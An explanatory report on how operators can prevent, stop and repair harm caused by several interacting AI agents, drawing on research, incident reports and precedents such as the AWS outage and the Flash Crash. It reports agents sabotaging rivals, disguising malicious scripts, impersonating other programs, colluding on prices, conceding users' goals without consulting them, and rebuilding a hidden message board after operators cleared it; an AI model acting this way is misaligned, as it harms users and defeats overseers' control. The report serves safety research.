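# Coordinated response when several AI agents cause shared harm

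## What shared harm is and what a coordinated response involves

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with some independence. It plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, set prices and process insurance claims, and private individuals use them to manage email and book travel. As agents become more numerous, those belonging to different people increasingly act on the same accounts, markets, software and customers. A shared harm is one that the actions of two or more agents contributed to. A coordinated response is the joint work of noticing, stopping, repairing, reporting and explaining such a harm.

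Checking each agent separately is a poor guide to how several will behave together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also says that some hazards are wholly absent when agents operate alone, so a test of one agent cannot predict them.

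This can happen even if the agents exchange no messages and have no information about each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write. Few of the firms consulted for the report in mid-2026 had connected their agents on purpose, but the agents could still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

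### Who is involved

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on. An affected party is a person or organisation harmed by the agents' actions, whether or not it uses agents itself.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and operator of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and Hugging Face was the affected party. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes another incident, in which the roles are harder to assign. A model developed by Meta breached another company's systems during a test, but Meta says an outside testing firm, Irregular, mistakenly gave the model internet access through a misconfiguration. Whether Meta, Irregular or both count as the operator depends on who could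 have stopped the run. The same question arises in ordinary business when a company buys a customer-service agent from a supplier that also hosts it. Reid and colleagues treat the two firms as jointly deploying a single agent, which seems right, since either may be able to switch it off.

The agent itself holds no such role, because nobody can fine it or make it pay. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October 2026 panel in Washington where the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke argued that the law would look to the company's conduct and would not treat the model as the responsible party.

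### A cancelled flight

In a hypothetical case, an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and its agent (A) rebooks her on another. Her travel agency's agent (B) also responds to the cancellation by buying a non-refundable replacement ticket for $600. Her own assistant (C) then finds two itineraries for one trip and cancels one, which costs her a prepaid hotel night worth $300. Her total loss is $900.

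Each action was reasonable given the information the agent had. Airlines should rebook stranded passengers, a travel agency should get its client to her destination, and an assistant that finds a double booking should clear it up. But the $600 was wasted only because A and B both acted, and the hotel night was lost only because C then cleared up the double booking. The airline, the agency and the traveller are the three operators, and the traveller is also the affected party. The three agents may come from three developers, or from one that supplied the same model to all three operators.

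### Five ways in which actions combine into harm

The simplest kind of shared harm is a conflict over one object, such as an account, a file or a booking. For example, one agent might extend a customer's subscription while another closes her account. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a drastic case in August 2026. In an experiment, it gave several agents access to one computer system and told them to migrate the same Python backend into different programming languages, at first without telling any of them that the others existed. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that within four hours of detecting one another, the agents were fighting and treating the others' changes as deliberate interference. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* gives the number of agents as three and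 lists killed processes, disabled accounts and self-replicating malware. Because Anthropic had built the conflict into the instructions, the experiment shows how far such a dispute can go but provides little evidence of how often one would start.

Agents can duplicate an action without disagreeing, as when two accounting agents each pay the same invoice. A and B did this with the flight. Reid and colleagues have no separate category for duplicated actions, but having one is useful in practice. Either action would have been correct by itself, so the obvious repair is to withdraw one of them. The risk is withdrawing the wrong one, or having both agents withdraw their own and leave the customer with nothing.

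Errors can also pass from one agent to the next, as when a chatbot forwards a travel request without a departure airport and the booking agent fills in the wrong city. A well-documented case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist. Barrak's *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, measured how similar errors spread through a pipeline of a planner, an executor and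 a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Agents can cause shared harm without any of them making an error, if many make the same move at once. For example, thousands of shopping agents might switch to one energy retailer after a small price cut, then all leave for the next cheapest when the retailer raises its price to cope with the demand. Nobody has yet documented this among language-model agents on a real market, though simpler trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. There is some reason to expect it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The models were answering test questions,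 and it is unclear how far the result carries over to buying and selling, but it suggests that agents from different operators are less independent of each other than their number implies.

Overuse of a shared resource is the oldest of these problems. If several agents share a daily allowance of calls to an online service and each uses it freely, the allowance can run out for all of them, including those that made few calls. Language-model agents have overused simulated fisheries and pastures in a test called GovSim.

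The earlier *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agents' incentives to distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives are shared or aligned, and conflict as a failure to reach a mutually acceptable outcome among agents whose interests diverge. Collusion is cooperation that harms others. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Hammond and colleagues distinguish these three from seven risk factors that can underlie any of them, including unequal information, network effects and weak commitments.

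Sorting by incentive helps a designer who can still change the agents' goals. It is less useful to someone responding to a harm, who first sees what happened to the account or the booking and may never learn what instructions the other agents had. The traveller needs to know that she holds two bookings before she needs to know whether A and B had compatible goals. Her case also fits more than one kind, since A and B make duplicate bookings and C's cancellation then conflicts with one of them.

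Collusion is a difficult case because pricing agents may settle on high prices through a long series of small adjustments, with no single event to respond to. Reid and colleagues add that operators usually gain from collusion at consumers' expense. An operator therefore has little reason to notice when its agent colludes.

### What each operator can see and stop

How much an operator can do about shared harm depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share: singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

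| Setting | What an operator can see | What it can stop | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator controls all agents (singular governance) | Every agent, with its logs and messages | Any agent, workflow or access to a tool | Actions within its own systems, if it kept earlier states |
| Several operators share agreed rules (federated governance) | Its own agents, and whatever the rules oblige others to disclose | Its own agents; a platform may also pause or suspend those of others | Little once a deal or data has reached another organisation, unless the rules allow a cancellation period |
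| Strangers meet with no common authority (open environments) | Its own agents; often not who runs the others, or whether they are AI at all | Its own agents | Nothing outside its own systems without others' help |

Even a single operator with authority over all the agents has a limited view of what they do. The information needed to reconstruct an event is spread across the working memories of several agents, and the agents act faster than people can review. If a supervising agent has started sub-agents, they can keep running after the operator shuts the supervisor down.

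Shared rules are normal in much of economic life. Reid and colleagues compare them to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but runs smoothly because an international framework covers both. For agents, the framework might be a marketplace's terms of use, message formats and identity checks. The marketplace can then watch for patterns across all its participants that no single seller could detect. However, each operator loses the power to take back its agent's commitments. In one of the report's constructed examples, a buyer realizes during a negotiation that it gave its purchasing agent a limit of $20,000 instead of $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer could have stopped its agent at any time before the deal closed, but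 now the supplier holds a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

Where there is no common authority, an operator may be unable to tell whom it is dealing with. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human principals (the people on whose authority agents act) for more than 1.5 million agents. An operator in this position can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions and treat every other agent as a possible adversary. Or it can give its agent more freedom and have it deal with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, but this would require identity registers and reputation systems, which Reid and colleagues judge to be largely immature.

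An operator can also move from one setting to another without noticing. A company that built its service desk for human customers controls every agent involved until a customer sends her own agent, and the company may be unable to tell when this happens. Similarly, in the traveller's case, the airline and the agency may well have a contract that covers their agents, but neither has any arrangement with C. The airline's records show a rebooking and the agency's show a purchase, and only C could see both itineraries. Each operator can stop only one of the three agents.

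The three settings are an analytical scheme based on published research and talks with a selection of firms. The report does not estimate how common each setting is. Its evidence is strongest for agents under one operator, and, according to the report, nobody has yet observed agents taking over the infrastructure of an open environment at scale.

### The stages of a response

A coordinated response starts before any harm, with arrangements that let agents avoid conflicting actions and settle the conflicts that occur anyway. Once damage begins, the first task is containment, which means preventing further damage before anyone fully knows the cause. For the traveller, this would mean freezing all three agents so that none buys or cancels anything more.

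The next step is repair. Operators can reverse some actions, but others require a compensating action, a new action that offsets one they can't undo, such as a refund for a charge. The operators also have to tell affected parties and, in some cases, public authorities what happened. This goes better if they have agreed beforehand who informs whom.

Explaining the harm takes longer. Investigators use traces, which are ordered records of what each agent received, decided and did, to find which agents' actions produced the outcome. This is called causal attribution, and it does not settle who is to blame. Responsibility is the share of an outcome for which it is fair to hold someone to account, while liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. The two can differ, since a court may order one company to pay for a loss to which several contributed. Operators also need a reason to take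 part at every stage, and they may lack one if they bear the burden of helping with a loss suffered by a stranger.

Much of this has precedents in older fields. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the Gradient Institute report, claims that none of the failures in it is entirely new, and that agents only make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch in time. The report itself, however, describes some failures as new, though it borrows practices such as separated duties and audit trails from the management of human organisations. For example, one flaw repeated identically across a population of agents has no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently.

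Cybersecurity has the most developed routine for incidents. An abstract by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services for an event at NIST (2026), the United States' standards institute, describes the traditional lifecycle as four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a final review. No phase is devoted to dividing responsibility among several operators. Saul warned that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their incident plans. NIST has asked whether its existing guidance is sufficient for AI, and whether AI incidents differ from others at all. One of its two planned initial workstreams concerns attacks on AI systems, a narrower problem than harm among agents that nobody attacked.

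## How agents avoid and settle conflicting actions

Many conflicts between agents start when one agent reads a record, plans for some minutes, and then acts without noticing that another agent has changed the record in the meantime. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a small example on a Kubernetes cluster, which runs a company's software across many machines. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong version. A repair agent had to fix them all, while a release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, named geo, that would later take a small share of customer traffic. The release agent copied geo while it was still faulty. The repair agent had listed the broken services before the copy existed, so it fixed only the three on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the fault.

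If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the right version. Everything the agents read was correct at the time, so Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives each agent in a team its own files to change. That would not have helped here either, because these two agents never wrote to the same object.

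When agents write to the same object without any controls, they erase each other's work. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry, and the latest write always replaced the earlier ones. Work disappeared without an error message in all 20 trials. It is harder to say how often this happens outside experiments. *S-Bus* and Lyu and colleagues both cite a 2025 audit by Cemri and colleagues of some 200 records of multi-agent runs. According to *S-Bus*, consistency errors accounted for 23 to 31 per cent of the failures in one popular framework. Lyu and colleagues use a broader category from the same audit, agents working at cross purposes, which they say accounted for more than a third of all failures.

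Database engineers have dealt with conflicting actions for decades, and their methods work well in ordinary software. The methods are harder to apply to language-model agents, mainly because an agent may take minutes on the kind of job a database finishes in milliseconds.

### Locks and reservations

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a record until the agent releases it. Other agents that need the record have to wait, so two agents can't change it at once. If agents also lock whatever they read, locks prevent errors like the faulty trial copy too. But if an agent crashes while holding a lock, the record stays blocked until someone steps in. Two agents can also deadlock, which means each holds a lock the other needs and both wait forever. The usual fix is to cancel one agent's work and have that agent start again.

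A reservation (engineers call it a lease) is a lock that expires, so if the holder crashes, other agents can carry on once it runs out. But a slow holder can still cause a conflict. Suppose a reservation lasts two minutes and the agent needs three to work out its next step. By then another agent may hold the reservation, and the slow agent writes anyway, using stale information. The standard protection is to number the reservations in order and reject any write whose number is lower than one already accepted. This also stops an agent that ignores the expiry, provided that every route to the record includes the check. An agent can still bypass it through an unguarded route, such as a website meant for human customers.

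Agents can also cause trouble while they wait. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A reservation scheme for agents therefore needs a queue, or at least a limit on how often each agent can request a place.

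In the case of the traveller with the cancelled flight, the airline could let one agent at a time reserve the task of rebooking her for ten minutes. The airline's agent, A, reserves it. The travel agency's agent, B, checks the airline's record before buying anything, sees that the task is reserved and waits. A books the new flight, enters it in the record and releases the reservation. B now has no reason to spend $600, and the traveller's own assistant, C, finds one itinerary and leaves it alone. If A crashes, the reservation expires after ten minutes and B can take over.

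The reservation has to cover the task, because A and B were booking different seats and reserving one of them would not have prevented the conflict. It also works only if B can see the airline's record and B's operator has agreed to respect the reservation. The ten-minute limit is a compromise. If A crashes, the last seat that evening may sell while B waits, but a much shorter reservation could expire while A is still working.

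### Version checks

A version check lets all agents work at once and looks for conflicts only when one writes. The record has a version number. An agent notes this number when it reads the record and sends it back with its change. If the number is still current, the change goes through. Otherwise, the agent must read the record again and redo its work. This prevents the silent overwriting in the *S-Bus* test. A crashed agent also leaves no lock behind, though it may leave a job half done. An agent that sends no version number can still overwrite others' work unless the record rejects such writes.

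The check also protects only against changes to things the system knows the agent has read. This is a serious limitation because agents read widely, often searching whole folders to find one line. *S-Bus* uses each agent's web traffic to reconstruct what the agent has read, but Lyu and colleagues report that 74 per cent of reads in its test on software tasks did not appear in that traffic.

The check also has to happen in the same step as the write, because an earlier check may be out of date by the time the agent acts. An error of this kind set off the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

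### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The programs behind the outage were ordinary automation and used no language model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes two of them. The Planner regularly writes a new plan assigning machines to the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. The Enactor puts the latest plan into effect, one address at a time. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so that the work continues if one fails. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in force.

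On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At that moment the slow Enactor reached the database's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now live, so the address no longer led to any machine.

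The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers in the region had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours. A version check made as part of the write at each address would have stopped the old plan. A clean-up that first checked whether a plan was in use would not have deleted the live one. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the timing error before turning them back on.

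Time-limited reservations, called leases, slowed the recovery. The system that launches customers' virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine and has to confirm it every few minutes. It couldn't confirm them while the database was down, so they began to expire. When the database came back, so many machines needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they cut the incoming work and restarted some of the servers that managed the leases. Every machine had a lease again at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered. Expiry protects well against the crash of one holder, but here it made things worse because thousands of leases lapsed together.

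Language-model agents are more vulnerable to stale checks than the Enactor was. Lyu and colleagues point out that whatever an agent reads stays unchanged in its working text, so the agent treats the old value as true until it rereads the record or receives notice of a change.

### Requests that are safe to repeat

When an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

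A request identifier prevents a repeated payment request from being processed twice. The agent attaches a unique code to the payment, and the recipient keeps a list of the codes it has already processed. When a code arrives again, the recipient returns the original result and takes no further action. Actions that have the same effect however often an agent repeats them, such as setting a subscription to end on 1 March, don't need an identifier. Creating a booking does, because repeating the request would make a second booking.

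The agent has to save the code before it sends the request. If it crashes and restarts with a new code, the recipient will treat the second attempt as a new order. A language model that writes each request from scratch could easily make this mistake, so it is safer for the surrounding software to create and store the codes. A repeated request may also return outdated information, such as "booking confirmed" after somebody has cancelled the booking. If an agent leaves out the code, the recipient can protect itself only by rejecting the request.

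Request identifiers stop an agent from repeating its own request, but they wouldn't have saved the traveller her $600, because A and B each made a single request with its own code. The sellers could have caught the duplicate only if both codes referred to the same thing, such as the passenger and her cancelled flight, and both sellers looked them up in the same place. This is similar to the reservation on the rebooking task and needs the same agreement between operators.

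### Priority rules

A priority rule settles in advance which agent gives way. For example, a booking platform might let a passenger's assistant overrule an airline's agent. If every agent can work out the ranking for itself, they need few messages, and they can't deadlock as long as the lower-ranked agent always yields. The rule fails if the top-ranked agent crashes and the rest keep waiting for it, so the wait needs a time limit. An agent with outdated information may not know that a higher-ranked agent has arrived. And an agent that ignores its rank gains an advantage when the others obey, unless something blocks its action.

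Ties are a particular problem among agents built on the same model, because they tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at the same time on a joint programming project, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. If two such agents are told to step aside when in doubt, both could step aside. A tie-breaking rule has to use something that differs between them.

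Airliners avoid conflicting manoeuvres with a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The unit in each aircraft tracks nearby aircraft through radio signals from their transponders. If a collision threatens, the unit instructs its pilots to climb or descend and sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same manoeuvre. The other unit then selects the opposite one. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it works without further negotiation because every aircraft has a different address and both units apply the rule in the same way.

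On 1 July 2002 this coordination worked correctly above Überlingen in southern Germany, and two aircraft still collided. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on converging paths, and he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on board.

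The German investigators found that the rules on how crews should use TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The two TCAS units had coordinated complementary manoeuvres, but the crews had no common rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. International procedures now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS in that case. A later version of the software can also detect when one aircraft is not following its instruction and reverse the other aircraft's instruction.

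Agents can easily receive conflicting instructions from two authorities. B's operator may have told it to get clients onto the next available flight, while a booking platform tells it to wait for A. The operators should decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, and A's operator needs to know too. A human supervisor who overrides one agent without seeing what the agents have already agreed is in much the same position as the controller. But TCAS is an easier case because its units choose between a few manoeuvres, follow one certified standard and share the goal of avoiding a collision.

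### Tests with language-model agents

Lyu and colleagues compared several of these methods using language-model agents. They took ten tasks from two existing test sets, one of simulated office work and one of repairs to live software, and added to each a second agent whose work would conflict with the first agent's. Using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, they ran each pair ten times under each method. The table shows the times for the trial-copy case and the average speed over all ten pairs, relative to running the agents one after the other.

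| Method | Trial-copy case | Result | Average speed, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct | 1 |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | Faulty copy | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct | 1.04 |
| Version checks | 63.7 seconds | Correct | 0.93 |
| Fixed order with notices | 32.8 seconds | Correct | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly. Locks and version checks prevented most of the errors but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. The agents began by reading widely, so each soon held locks that the other needed, and they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. With version checks, a single conflict discarded all of an agent's work, so the agents used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as when they ran in turn. Lyu and colleagues report that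 measurements of another system, Atomix, showed the same pattern.

Their own method, the last row of the table, puts the agents in an order at the start, then lets them work at the same time. If an earlier agent in the order changes something that a later one has already read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected work. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so two agents can never wait for each other. In the trial-copy case, the release agent learned that geo had changed and corrected the version in its copy 6.4 seconds after the repair. Under version checks, it had to start again, which took about 29 seconds.

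The software can also undo writes that were made in the wrong order. It can't undo a payment or an email, so it delays such actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished. In the traveller's case, B's non-refundable purchase would have waited until A was done.

The method depends on agents judging the notices correctly. In five of 100 trials, an agent wrongly dismissed a notice as irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better but have not tested this. They also designed the conflicts themselves, used only two agents at a time, and routed every action through a single piece of software. One operator could set up such routing within its own systems, but an airline, a travel agency and a passenger would first have to agree on whose software to use and let it see everything their agents read and wrote.

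*Position* (2026) argues that such controls will still be needed as models improve. As the number of agents grows, it says, some conflict becomes nearly certain however good the models are, and nobody can inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's training. Anthropic's results on this point are mixed. It had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. In the groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models completed most of theirs, which suggests that better models avoid more conflicts. However, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by working together less, with agents keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files.

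### Negotiation and Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment

Locks and priority rules can decide which agent acts first, but they can't reconcile incompatible goals. Agents can sometimes negotiate a compromise, or discover that their operators want different things and ask the operators to decide. Negotiation prevents conflicting actions only if the agents recognise the disagreement and keep to what they agree. If one crashes partway through the negotiation, the others need a deadline and a default outcome. An agreement may also be based on outdated information, and an agent can break it unless someone enforces it. *Position* adds that negotiating in natural language uses a lot of expensive model time.

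In an Anthropic experiment, agents had to convert one program into different languages, and nobody had arranged how they would avoid or settle conflicts. In each four-hour run, three copies of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on the program, which was stored on a fourth. Anthropic recorded 120 runs per model.

Every model tested soon turned to sabotage. The agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs, and they planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One Opus 4.8 agent disguised its script as a system health monitor so that the others would leave it running.

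Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one gave up, and by truce when all three agreed on a solution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Even in some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. After many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised in notes to each other and asked for a human to step in.

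In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers handed over the codebase. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Such a contest stops the sabotage, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for without consulting those users. Permission to do a job doesn't necessarily let an agent give it up in a negotiation, so operators would be wise to specify which concessions need their approval.

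Anthropic set up this conflict on purpose, but a similar one has also happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a case from the company's internal use in which agents solving maths problems were started in the same folder by mistake. The agents stopped each other's processes and launched decoys to protect their own. Their goals were compatible, but they shared files and a limit on requests. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic found no other such case.

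Teaching agents to get along can also encourage collusion. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson sees a conflict between training aims, because agents that defer readily to other agents may join a group's misconduct, while agents trained to resist exploitation may defend their own task too aggressively. Limiting what agents may negotiate about and letting operators read the exchange would reduce the risk of collusion but probably not remove it, since the sellers matched prices even without a direct channel.

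### Same format, different meanings

All of these methods depend on the agents meaning the same thing by a record, a booking or a cancellation. Shared protocols only partly ensure this. The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent calls a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents exchange messages and tasks. These protocols let an agency's software recognise a message as a request to cancel booking 4417, but they don't specify what that booking includes.

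The traveller may have lost her hotel night because C and the agency used the same word differently. Suppose C sends a valid request to cancel one of two "bookings", by which it means a flight. The agency uses "booking" for everything it sold under that number, including the prepaid room, so its system cancels the flight and the room. It replies "success", which is true by the agency's definition, and every message passes the format check. "Confirmed" can cause similar trouble if one company uses it for a seat on hold and another for a ticket the customer has paid for.

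Ordinary software has failed this way at great expense. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a contractor's program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and NASA's navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds. The numbers looked normal but were too small by a factor of about 4.45. In a less dramatic case, during the AWS outage, Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system instead responded with invalid information, and the site shut out legitimate customers.

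An agent can also send a well-formed message that is deliberately false. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" in a routine status check, so that a rival agent's monitoring script would mistake the program for the rival's own.

Language models can help with misunderstandings because they can often work out what an unfamiliar phrase means, where older software would stop with an error. But they can also settle on a plausible wrong meaning and carry on, with no error message to reveal the mistake. More context doesn't always solve this. Lyu and colleagues note that an agent reviewing code from several others usually can't reconstruct why each one wrote its code the way it did.

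Operators can reduce the risk by agreeing on definitions and units and testing them on difficult examples, such as a package with one refundable part. Before taking an action that is hard to reverse, the receiving agent can also describe the effect in concrete terms. For example, the agency's agent might reply that the request will cancel a flight on Tuesday and a hotel night worth $300, with no refund for the room. C could then compare this with what the traveller wanted, or ask her if it didn't know.

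## How several agents are stopped at once

Stopping one agent may achieve little when several are already causing damage. If the travel agency switched off its agent, B, just after B bought the $600 ticket, the traveller's assistant, C, would still find two itineraries and cancel one. A joint stop halts every agent that could add to the harm, even if nobody yet knows which of them caused it.

### The steps of a joint stop

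A stop begins with a trigger, such as a customer's complaint or a measurement that crosses a limit. For the traveller, it could be a second itinerary for the same trip. The trigger has to cover the combined result, which neither the airline nor the agency can see alone. If an AI system monitors the agents, Anderson recommends building it on a different model from theirs, ideally one from another family, because whatever makes one copy of a model go wrong may affect the other copies too.

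Someone then needs the authority to call the stop. No operator here can stop another's agent, so the operators could grant this power in advance to a booking platform they all use. It would be sensible to let any operator demand a short stop, since having to persuade the others first would cause delay, and to leave longer stops to the platform.

A stop signal may arrive late or never, and it works only if the agent complies. It is safer for the platform to refuse all further changes to the trip. The platform can also give each agent a permission that expires after a minute unless renewed, so that an agent that loses contact also stops. But if the renewal service fails, every agent stops. A similar problem with expiring leases slowed Amazon's recovery in 2025.

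Freezing an agent may also leave things worse than letting it run. Suppose the airline's agent, A, has given up the traveller's old seat but hasn't yet confirmed the new one. If A is frozen then, she has no seat. Each agent therefore needs a rule for unfinished work, which might be to complete the current step, undo it or hand it to a person. If an agent has sent a payment and received no reply, it should record the result as unknown and take no further action on the payment.

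Operators then have to confirm that the agents have stopped, preferably by checking the affected systems, since an agent's report may be wrong and its sub-agents may still be running. They should treat an agent that doesn't answer as active. Closing one communication channel is also weak evidence that the agents have stopped. Before the attack on Hugging Face came to light, OpenAI cleared its agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and Anderson reports that the agents eventually set it up again.

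The operators should also agree on conditions for restarting. Each agent should restart only after someone has found and removed the conflict and that agent has reread the records. The traveller's agents could restart one at a time, with C resuming only after A and B agree on a single itinerary.

### Four ways to stop or slow agents

Operators can choose among four measures that differ widely in reach. All are routine in ordinary software, but there is little evidence on how well they work with language-model agents from several operators.

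| Measure | Who can take it | What may continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | Its operator | Other agents, sub-agents and requests already sent | Low, if it is the right agent |
| Withdraw its credentials | Whoever issued them | The agent itself, through any other access it has | Jobs that the agent can no longer finish or undo |
| Slow all agents | The shared platform | The harm, at a lower rate | Delays for everyone |
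| Close the platform | The shared platform | Activity elsewhere | Harm to uninvolved users and to people attempting repairs |

Withdrawing an agent's credentials, the digital keys that give it access to a system, doesn't require the agent's cooperation and is useful when its operator can't be reached. But some systems accept an existing login until it expires, so the issuer may also have to end open sessions. If the agency's agent loses access halfway through a purchase, it can no longer cancel that purchase.

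Slowing all agents makes sense when the cause is unclear and the damage grows with the number of actions. It gives people time to investigate without completely interrupting service for most users. It would do little for the traveller, who lost $900 through only a few actions. She needs a complete freeze on her own trip alone, and a platform that can freeze one booking has little reason to shut down entirely.

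### Many agents responding to one signal

A signal that reaches every agent can cause a new problem if they all react to it in the same way. Suppose 100 agents send work to two servers, X and Y, and a status page shows each minute which server is busier. If every agent then moves to the less busy server, all 100 end up on the same one. A minute later the page shows the opposite, and they all move back. The load swings between the servers indefinitely, even though each agent's choice is sensible.

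Limiting how many agents can move at once damps the swings. If X starts with 80 agents and only a tenth of those on the busier server move each minute, X's load falls to 72, 65, 58, 52 and 47, then stays close to 50. The limit works less well if the information is old. If the page were five minutes behind, agents would keep leaving X after the loads were equal, and X would fall to about 28 agents before any returned.

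Restarting after a stop has the same problem, because a hundred agents that resume in the same second may overload the service and set off another stop. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, only about ten resume per minute. The software running the agents should pick the delay, since agents built on one model tend to make the same choice. Separate limits for stopping and restarting also help. A platform might stop new work at 90 per cent of capacity and allow it again only below 60 per cent, so that small changes around one limit don't keep switching the agents on and off.

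### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, reconstructed the events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The trading algorithms involved had far less freedom than today's AI agents, but they belonged to many operators. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, between 2 and 3 p.m.

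Prices had already fallen that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary and some press coverage, names the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

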